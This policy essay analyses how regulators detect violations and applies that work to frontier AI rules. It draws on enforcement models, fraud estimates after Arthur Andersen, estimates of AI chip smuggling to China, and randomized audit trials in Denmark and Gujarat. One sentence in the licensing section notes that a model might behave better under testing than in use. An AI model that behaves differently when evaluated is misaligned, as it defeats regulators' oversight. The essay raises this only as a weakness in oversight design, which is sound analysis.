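Even a regulator that commits can fail if companies change the violation after the regulator catches them. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a company that decides whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the company can pay to redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. When sanctions are limited, the model has three equilibria:

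- full compliance, in which the company never starts;
- harm until recognition, in which it violates until the regulator catches it and then stops;
- persistent redesign, in which it pays the sanction, changes the violation and continues.

In a simplified example, a violation earns $1 million a month, the sanction is $3 million and a redesign costs $2 million. The first version is profitable if it lasts more than three months before the regulator recognizes it. Each later version must last more than five months because it also has to cover the cost of the redesign.

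| Time to recognize each version | What the company does | Cases for the regulator in the first year | Months of harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Keeps redesigning | 1 | 12 |
| 6 months | Keeps redesigning | 2 | 12 |
| 4 months | Stops after the first case | 1 | 4 |
| 2 months | Complies | 0 | 0 |

The central finding of Jin and colleagues is that AI-assisted monitoring can move a company from repeatedly redesigning to causing harm only until the regulator recognizes it, but only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring can give the agency more work without reducing total harm. For example, cutting recognition time from 12 months to six doubles the regulator's caseload and prevents no harm. The company stops redesigning only when recognition takes less than five months.

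Companies can also use AI to make redesigns cheaper. If the cost of a redesign falls from $2 million to $500,000, the regulator in the example has to recognize each version within three and a half months instead of five. A chip smuggler may already be able to adapt cheaply, because opening another shell company costs little compared with the value of a shipment.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* develops the same idea for competition law and extends it to phishing, robocalls and investment scams. It distinguishes detection from recognition and argues that enforcement depends on how fast agencies learn new patterns of conduct. Competition authorities are already buying computational tools. Network Law Review's *Computational Antitrust*, which draws on contributions from 25 agencies, finds that the most common specific use is detecting bid-rigging, in which supposed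 competitors secretly agree on who will win a contract. The threshold result is a reason not to judge these tools by the number of cases they open.

The model is hard to apply to policy because nobody knows where the threshold lies for a given AI rule. It also assumes limited sanctions. If a regulator could suspend a company's license after a second offense, redesign would be much less attractive.

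### False alarms and too few reviewers

Monitoring software also flags companies that have done nothing wrong, and somebody has to check the flags. Jin and colleagues find that when human review is the bottleneck, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 filings, 500 of which contain violations, and its staff can review 300. They pick the 300 at random from the filings that the software flags.

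| Violations flagged | Compliant filings flagged | Total flags | Violations found by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 1,350 | about 89 |
| 90% | 20% | 2,350 | about 57 |
| 80% | 2% | 590 | about 203 |

The more sensitive software in the second row flags more violations, but reviewers catch fewer because false alarms take up their time. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 2% more than doubles the catches without any improvement in sensitivity.

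More auditing can also do harm when reviewers make mistakes. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that screens applicants, some of whom game the test. The firm's accuracy peaks at exactly the audit rate that deters gaming. If the firm audits less than that, gamers apply, but any extra audits only flag honest applicants by mistake, and eventually the qualified ones stop applying.

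The paper also compares combinations of detection and penalty that deter equally well. A private firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations chooses the largest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible, while a planner who counts that harm audits more and punishes less. In the paper's main example, where the harm from a false accusation rises with the square of the penalty, the best penalty does not depend on how much gamers gain, so if gaming becomes twice as profitable, the planner should double the audit rate and keep the penalty the same.

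An AI regulator will not know exactly what inspection rate is needed to deter violations, because it cannot observe what each company would gain by breaking the rules. For a catastrophic-risk rule, it makes sense to err on the high side, since a few unnecessary audits do far less harm than one missed violation. For a rule on hiring software, the difference in harm is smaller.

### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

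Another response to weak public inspection is to have private firms inspect instead. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and that relying on industry for technical standards takes decisions about values away from accountable public bodies. In a regulatory market, the government sets targets and licenses private regulators, and each AI company must hire one of these regulators to show that it meets the targets.

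*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay private regulators of AI companies. In the model, companies compete to bring a new capability to market, and skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. A regulator can pay extra to be good at detecting unsafe companies, or save the money and detect none. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how safe to be. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever of their peers do best.

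Paying a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches fails for the same reason that some companies keep violating in the simple inspection game. A good regulator deters violations, so it has nothing to catch and earns nothing. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant" incentives, under which the government pays every regulator except those that failed to catch an unsafe company. Suppose high-quality regulation costs a regulator 1 and the government pays 1.2, as in the paper's main case. When companies behave safely only under a high-quality regulator, the two schemes pay as follows.

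| | Good regulator | Poor regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment | 0.2 | 0 |

Under vigilant payments, being a good regulator is worth the cost unless companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. In that case, a good regulator with a detection rate of 0.6 keeps its payment only when it catches both of two competing companies, which happens 36% of the time, and it loses about 0.57 on average. Vigilant payments of this size can maintain good behavior but may not restore it in a market where violation is already the norm.

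In one setting of the model, where the regulator slows unsafe companies to half the speed of safe ones, a detection rate of about 0.6 best matches companies' behavior to what society would want. At much lower rates, companies skip safety work that society wants, and at higher rates they are cautious even where society would accept the risk for faster progress. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, and no real regulator should adopt it as a target. When disasters mostly hurt outsiders, the model supports higher detection rates and larger payments.

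The scheme also depends on the government finding the violations that private regulators miss, which the model assumes it always does. If it finds only a fraction m of them, a poor regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time, and the payment must exceed 1/m to make quality worthwhile. A payment of 1.2 is enough only if the government finds more than 83% of those violations. If it finds a quarter, the payment must exceed 4. A government with little ability to detect violations itself would therefore pay far more for private regulators, or get poor ones.

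Collusion could also break the scheme. A company that stands to win a large market can offer a regulator more for approval than the government pays for vigilance, and companies may prefer to hire regulators they expect to be lenient. Bova and colleagues suggest that a company would find it harder to capture many private regulators than one public agency, but they do not model capture.

They also compare the market with a government regulator that has the same detection rate. The government regulator deters all unsafe behavior where society wants safety, while the market leaves some undeterred. But the market interferes less where society would accept the risk. That advantage is small for catastrophic-risk rules, so the case for private regulators depends mainly on whether they would detect violations better than a public agency.

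### Licenses that noncompliant companies do not want

An AI provider usually knows more about its model than any inspector does. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose a mechanism that uses this knowledge. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a license from a menu. Each license sets how much revenue or market share the provider receives, up to a cap, based on how its model performs in the regulator's tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a noncompliant provider cannot expect to recover its fee from any license, while every compliant provider can expect a profit from at least one.

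In one of the paper's experiments, the fee was 15 and the cap was 250. The simplest license with those numbers pays 250 if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A provider whose model has a 6% chance of passing expects to receive 15, so it gains nothing by entering. A provider whose model has a 50% chance expects to receive 125. The regulator doesn't need to know which providers are compliant, as long as noncompliant models have no more than a 6% chance of passing its test.

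Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if any mixture of noncompliant models is also noncompliant (technically, the set of noncompliant distributions of test results must be closed and convex). Suppose a rule limits the average gap between a hiring tool's acceptance rates for men and women to 10 percentage points. A vendor has one model that favors men by 30 points and another that favors women by 30. It sends each applicant to one of them at random, so the measured gap is zero and the combination complies with the rule. But the combination's expected payment from any license is the average of what the two models would earn separately, so if neither can recover the fee, the combination can't either. The regulator has to either exclude a system that its own rule allows or offer licenses that also attract noncompliant vendors. It can avoid this problem by rewriting the rule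 so that the combination is noncompliant too.

The experiment with the fee of 15 compared two image classifiers that sorted photographs of land birds and water birds. The rule prohibited relying on the background, which one classifier did more than the other. The compliant model's license grew to the cap of 250, while the noncompliant one could not recover its fee. This shows that the mathematics works on a standard dataset, but no regulator has tried it on companies with money at stake.

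The mechanism assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A provider that submits one model and deploys another, or whose model behaves better under testing, could get a license it doesn't deserve. The mechanism also assumes that providers understand their own models. Negligent providers that wrongly believe their models comply will pay the fee and enter, and some will pass by luck. The regulator must also be able to keep unlicensed providers out of the market, which again requires inspections. None of the three state laws on frontier models requires a developer to buy a license before releasing a model.

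Rare failures are also hard to test for. Suppose a model is noncompliant if it gives dangerous help in at least 1 in 10,000 attempts. To keep such a model's chance of passing below 6%, the regulator would have to require about 28,000 independent tests without a single failure. That is feasible for automated questions with clear answers, but much harder when an expert must judge whether each answer would really help someone build a weapon.

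## Estimates of how many violations go uncaught

An enforcer can't work out the detection probability from its own records, because they contain only the violations it found. To estimate how many it missed, a researcher needs a second count of the same violations that depends less on ordinary enforcement. One method is to find companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny and see how many more violations came out. Economists have used this to measure how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Another method is to count an illegal trade twice, where the goods leave and where they arrive. Analysts have done this for smuggled AI chips, but for one end they had to assume a detection rate, which they took partly from research on fraud.

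### The fall of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large public companies in the United States. Late that year one of its clients, the energy company Enron, collapsed in an accounting scandal, and suspicion spread to all of Andersen's other clients. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems Andersen had missed. Journalists also looked for similar scandals, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

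Three economists treated this as a natural experiment. They followed 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before November 30, 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny could not have deterred these frauds, because they had already started. The economists then calculated

detection likelihood = share of other companies with a revealed fraud ÷ share of former Andersen clients with a revealed fraud

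Suppose 6% of companies in each group were committing fraud. If all of it came out at former Andersen clients and a third of it came out elsewhere, the revealed rates would be 6% and 2%. Dividing 2 by 6 gives the one-third detection rate at the other companies. The true fraud rate cancels out, so the calculation doesn't require it.

The formula holds only if fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse and all the fraud at former Andersen clients came to light afterward.

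The economists tested the first assumption on data from 1998 to 2000 and found that Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud or fraud risk. Earlier research had found more manipulation of earnings among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, but a separate comparison of Texas companies showed no significant difference. The economists then repeated the main comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and the gap disappeared. That suggests Andersen's clients were not simply more prone to fraud.

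They used four definitions of misconduct. The counts below follow from the study's totals and ratios.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrections to published accounts, beyond clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud alleged in class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
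| Accounting cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It pools only the first two rows, because a new auditor is most likely to find misconduct that shows up in the accounts. Pooling all four rows gives 0.38.

Some of the counts are small. If auditors had exposed two fewer frauds at former Andersen clients, the figure in the first row would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29. The likelihood of detecting class-action fraud was lower at companies with less than $750 million in assets (0.29) than at large ones (0.47), probably because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company.

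### From detected fraud to all fraud

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of such frauds that come to light, gives a total of about 10% of large companies, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. The same calculation for accounting violations, many of them much less serious, gives 41%.

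The economists call these figures lower bounds because the most likely failures of the second assumption would make them underestimate fraud. New auditors and journalists probably missed some fraud at former Andersen clients. If they exposed only 80% of it, the normal detection rate was about 26% and the true fraud rate about 13%. After Enron, auditors and regulators also watched other companies more closely than usual. That raised detection in the comparison group, so the ratio overstates how much fraud is detected in ordinary times.

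Other errors could push the estimate the opposite way. All the securities frauds are allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent. If suspicion of Andersen's clients also led to weak lawsuits, or led new auditors to correct borderline entries, some of the extra "fraud" was not fraud, and normal detection was better than 0.33. The 10% fraud rate is also based on that 0.33 detection rate. Using the 0.47 rate measured for the class-action cases would lower it to 7%. The economists prefer 0.33 because class actions cover misconduct such as secret price fixing, which a new auditor would probably miss.

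Other methods produce very different figures. Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, fitted a model of how chief executives manipulate earnings and estimated that 73% do so, with only a 6% likelihood of detection. Much of the difference arises because the model counts manipulation that would never lead to a lawsuit, so a detection rate means little without a definition of a violation.

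### Cartels and the period measured

Studies of price-fixing cartels usually estimate the chance of detection per year. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that US authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a conspiracy in a given year. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, found about 13% for the European Union. Both inferred the rate only from cartels that authorities eventually caught, so the true rate for all cartels is probably lower.

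The 33% figure for corporate fraud is much higher than these yearly figures largely because it covers 25 months. If the chance of detection was constant over that time, it comes to about 17% a year, close to the estimates for cartels. A cartel that lasts six years with a 15% yearly chance of detection has a 62% chance of being caught before it ends. Using the yearly rate in the penalty formula for that cartel would set the fine about four times too high.

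### AI chips that leave the legal supply chain

The most detailed estimate of violations of an AI rule concerns US export controls on chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is a leading AI chip that the controls cover. The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

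Epoch AI, a research group, made two estimates. The diversion estimate starts with public allegations, from indictments and investigative journalism, that chips left the legal supply chain. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up almost 90% of the total. Prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers (141,000 H100-equivalents), and the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to contain far fewer chips than the company had imported (111,000).

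The researchers then discounted the allegations, because some may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states that only $510 million worth of servers arrived, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. Epoch AI therefore used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for that case and zero to 50,000 chips for the Megaspeed case. It also assumed that reporting in general is about 80% accurate.

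Finally, Epoch AI divided the result by the share of smuggling that is detected. It used a median of about 25%, with a 90% interval that the main text gives as 10% to 80% and a note gives as 10% to 60%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, which it considered closer comparisons than drug smuggling. It also argued that chip smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments.

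The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a 25% detection rate, this implies that roughly 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents remained after the discounts. The table shows how the total changes with the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Total if the discounts are right | Total if every alleged chip reached China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 530,000 | 1.1 million |
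| 33% | 400,000 | 850,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 | 350,000 |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimated total by eight, and the evidence on diversion isn't enough to determine which rate is right. Citing the result as evidence that enforcers and journalists catch about a quarter of smuggled chips would also be circular, because the researchers assumed that figure.

### Chips on sale in China

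The resale estimate avoids the 25% assumption by using evidence from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors selling them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors and between 204 and 12,000 chips per vendor. If 75 vendors sold 1,600 chips each, which is near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, they would sell 120,000 chips a year. Because some buyers arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that vendors handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total in this example to about 146,000.

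The 2025 estimate uses a wider range for the number of vendors and allows for larger sellers between April and July. In those months the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips. The resale estimate for both years has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

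The two medians are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the intervals are so wide that the medians could agree by chance. The final figure of 660,000 is an average of the two sets of simulations, with more weight on diversion. This average is less sensitive to the detection rate than the diversion estimate alone. With equal weights, a 10% detection rate would put the total at about 1 million, and an 80% rate at about 430,000.

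Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The estimates share some sources, and five of the smaller cases appear in both datasets.

### How independent the other estimates are

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate for 2024. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of 140,000 smuggled chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model covers small orders placed by shell companies and large orders placed by cloud companies acting as fronts. CNAS also found 132 online listings in China for restricted chips, which together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

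ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 and 452,000 in total. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets where the source states them.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
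| Total, H100-equivalents | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI gives a higher figure for 2025 mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were Nvidia's newer B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s. The estimates in the table are not fully independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and modeled 2025 in a similar way, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the same work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, the mistake probably affects the other estimates too.

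The medians are also sensitive to single cases. The Supermicro indictment alone raised the ChinaTalk model's estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000. A companion article offers only weak support for the smuggling estimate. It worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI models need and reached the same figure for China's total supply, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips make up only about 16% of that total, so the smuggling estimate could be wrong by half without changing the total by more than a tenth.

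Policy discussions often omit the ranges around estimates. For example, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) cited an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 as a single number.

### Evidence since April 2026

The research organization C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data for restricted chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the total because it counted only chips mentioned explicitly in documents. These figures are firm evidence that smuggling continues, but they give almost no information about its scale.

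Trade statistics offer a better check because they don't require an assumed detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips at the same prices as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. However, countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and the gap may include chips from cases already public.

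The public allegations of chip smuggling that Epoch AI compiled total 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 171,000 if Megaspeed's chips are all accounted for. Nvidia's audit in late 2025 failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Megaspeed denies smuggling.

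But Grunewald, who helped write the CNAS estimate, also describes a report that Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought. If each is equivalent to one H100 and all arrived by the end of 2025, the alleged total would be between 411,000 and 522,000.

An analyst who kept the 25% detection rate would now raise the estimate of total smuggling. But the same news could equally mean that the detection rate is higher than 25%, because shipments that counted as undetected in April have since been discovered. Investigations can take years. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, according to the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), and was still open in November 2026. Chips smuggled in early 2024 had two years to be discovered before Epoch AI published its estimate,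 while chips smuggled in December 2025 had four months, so a single detection rate for both is a rough average.

The detection rate counts discoveries by journalists as well as by the government, so a smuggler's chance of facing a penalty is lower than this rate. Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the current administration, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice.

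Like Andersen's clients, Megaspeed came under close scrutiny. Reporters traced nearly 400 servers with restricted chips to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). But this case can't be used to estimate a detection rate in the same way. Andersen's clients came under suspicion because of their auditor, whereas Megaspeed did because investigators already thought it might be diverting chips. Dividing its rate of revealed violations by that of other importers would therefore mix the effect of closer scrutiny with that of worse behavior.

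### What applies to frontier developers

No one has measured a detection rate for violations by frontier developers, and neither 25% nor 33% is a safe substitute. Shareholders who lose money to corporate fraud have a reason to look for it, because they can sue. Smuggling leaves shipping records, customs entries and servers that somebody can photograph. If a developer quietly skips a dangerous-capability test, the violation may injure no one and leave no physical trace outside the company.

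Some features of the AI industry make detection more likely. There are few frontier developers, journalists and rival companies watch them closely, and outside researchers can test their public models. The developers also have thousands of employees, and employees have played an important part in uncovering corporate fraud. However, these advantages mostly apply to released models. A developer can break a promise about security or internal use without any change that an outsider could see.

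Developers also hold most of the evidence, including test results, records of who approved a release, and logs of what their models did. The chip trade shows the risk of relying on the company with the best records. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly told Congress that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. In December 2026, Huang accepted under oath that some had been, according to a congressman quoted in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026). Huang still said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

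Estimating detection separately for each duty makes more sense than estimating it for each company. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, so close to 100% of missing frameworks should be detected within weeks. A false statement in a framework may come out only if an employee speaks up or an investigator obtains internal files. An average detection rate of 33% across the two would be too low for missing frameworks and possibly far too high for false statements.

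The small number of companies also makes it hard to estimate the violation rate from experience. Suppose there are 10 developers, each has a 10% chance of committing a serious violation in a given year, and the enforcer detects a third of violations. The chance of a year with no detected violations is about 71%. If the violation rate were three times as high, it would still be about 35%. The enforcer would need several years in a row without a detected violation to tell the two rates apart, and by then the companies and their models would have changed.

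Auditors could collect better evidence by counting individual duties instead of companies. Suppose two auditors independently check the same 500 safety commitments. The first finds 10 violations, the second finds 12, and 4 appear on both lists. The first auditor found 4 of the second auditor's 12, which suggests that the first auditor detects about a third of violations and that there are about 30 in total. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. The method overstates the detection rate when some violations are easy for both auditors to find and others are hidden from both, as deliberate evasion would be. Random checks avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on which violations attract attention.

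## Controlled experiments with audits and inspections

An agency that randomly selects whom to audit gets a representative sample of those it regulates, which its ordinary case files never provide. If it also randomly varies the threat of an audit, it can measure how much checking changes behavior, because the groups facing more and less scrutiny otherwise differ only by chance. Researchers have run such trials with taxpayers in Denmark and polluting factories in India. None has run one with frontier AI developers, so how well the results apply to AI depends on how similar the conditions are.

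### Income that somebody else reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves, such as earnings from their own business. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported.

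The explanation is that the chance of detection differs between lines of a tax return. Suppose a tax office audits 2% of returns. A carpenter who leaves out a cash job has at most a 2% chance of being caught through an audit that year. An employee who leaves out a salary is almost certain to be caught, because a computer compares the return with the employer's report. Business owners might also be less honest than employees, but that wouldn't explain why a letter made them declare more.

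For AI, the nearest equivalent to an employer's report is a cloud provider's record of the computing power it has rented out. Training a model with 10^26 FLOPs, the threshold in the three state laws, would occupy 30,000 H100 chips for about three months at typical efficiency. A provider would almost certainly notice a customer of that size. If a law required providers to report such jobs, those reports could expose a developer that falsely claimed to be below the threshold.

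The comparison with wages has weaknesses. An employer usually has no reason to hide a salary, since it wants to deduct it from its taxable profit, but a cloud provider may own shares in the developer or, like Google, be the developer. A developer could also split its training among several providers, and the authority would then have to add up their records. The records also don't show whether a customer tested the resulting model for dangerous capabilities, only how much computing it used. For most duties under SB 53, large developers are closer to the carpenter than to the employee, because most of what they must disclose comes from their own files.

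### Random audits as a measurement

Random audits can also measure the violation rate directly, whereas the studies of fraud and chip smuggling had to infer it. The agency still has to allow for violations its auditors miss. If a city audits randomly chosen employers and finds violations at 6% of them, and its auditors catch three quarters of the employers with violations, the true rate is 8%. The city would need separate evidence of how many its auditors catch. Even a thorough tax audit can miss cash that left no trace, so the rate auditors find is usually a minimum.

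The precision of an estimated violation rate depends on the sample size. With 20,000 audits and a 5% violation rate, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points. With only 10 frontier developers, one violator moves the rate by 10 percentage points, so an auditor would do better to sample individual records at random, such as safety tests, access logs or decisions to release a model. If a careful check of 300 randomly drawn records finds no violations, the rate of violations that such a check would find among all the records is probably below 1%.

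That figure applies only to the records from which the auditor draws, and a test that the developer never ran may have no record. Records from one company also share the same managers and software, so a clean sample from one developer is weak evidence about another.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the plant

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet plants could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

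Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on 473 plants, most of them textile factories. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 randomly chosen ones had a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), against an average of 24,000 that plants reported paying under the old system.
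- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares audits with re-checks for all pollutants, and the last row is derived from the others.

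| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Violations reported, as a share of actual violations | 35% | 86% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as compliant, and the new system cut that by about 80%. For airborne particles, 73% of the old system's audit reports, but only 19% of the re-checks, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean.

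In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more violations at the plants where they had been assigned and re-checked. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Cleaner plants, but hardly more compliance

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

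The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

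The reform reduced the harm, but an agency that judged it by the violation rate would have called it a failure. A rough calculation in the paper puts the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. For AI rules, the pattern of penalties matters as much as the audit reform, because more truthful audits will change little if the Attorney General of Illinois never acts on unfavorable ones.

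The reform also did not raise the share of plants that submitted audits. About 30% of the plants in the trial submitted none in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. An AI developer that claims to fall below a computing threshold would likewise escape a better audit.

### Audits that an AI developer pays for

The Illinois ban on financial ties between auditor and developer is one safeguard against bias. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes others: fees that do not depend on the result, public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and client, and limits on selling the client other services. These measures would remove some obvious reasons for bias, but a firm known for leniency can still expect more business as long as the developer chooses the auditor, even if every fee is flat. Gujarat limited how many consecutive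 years an auditor could work for the same client and threatened auditors with decertification, but these rules did not overcome that incentive.

A legislature can't tell from the trial which part of the reform to copy, because Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package. They argue that each part depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, a re-check does little to reduce the value of a reputation for leniency. If an assigned auditor's fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, the auditor may skip them. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had its own effect, because the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the increase.

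Re-checks are the part of these experiments that AI regulators could most easily adapt. Suppose a regulator repeats a random 20% of the tests an auditor relied on. An auditor who falsified one result has a 20% chance of being exposed, but one who falsified 10 has an 89% chance. Repeating a small share of tests would therefore usually catch auditors who falsify results often, but it would usually miss a single false result, even one about the most dangerous capability. For a catastrophic-risk rule, the regulator should repeat the most important tests every time.

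The engineering colleges could take their own samples from a plant's chimney or drain, whereas *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that AI developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. A re-checker who sees only the logs the developer gave the first auditor would probably repeat the first auditor's mistakes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that auditors be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer can't get a pass by withholding information. It also calls for research on when and how evaluators can be swayed. No one can say whether the error rate of AI audits is close to Gujarat's 29% until someone re-checks a sample of them.

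### More inspections, chosen at random

The regulator in Gujarat also sends its own inspectors to plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in which the regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants but had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

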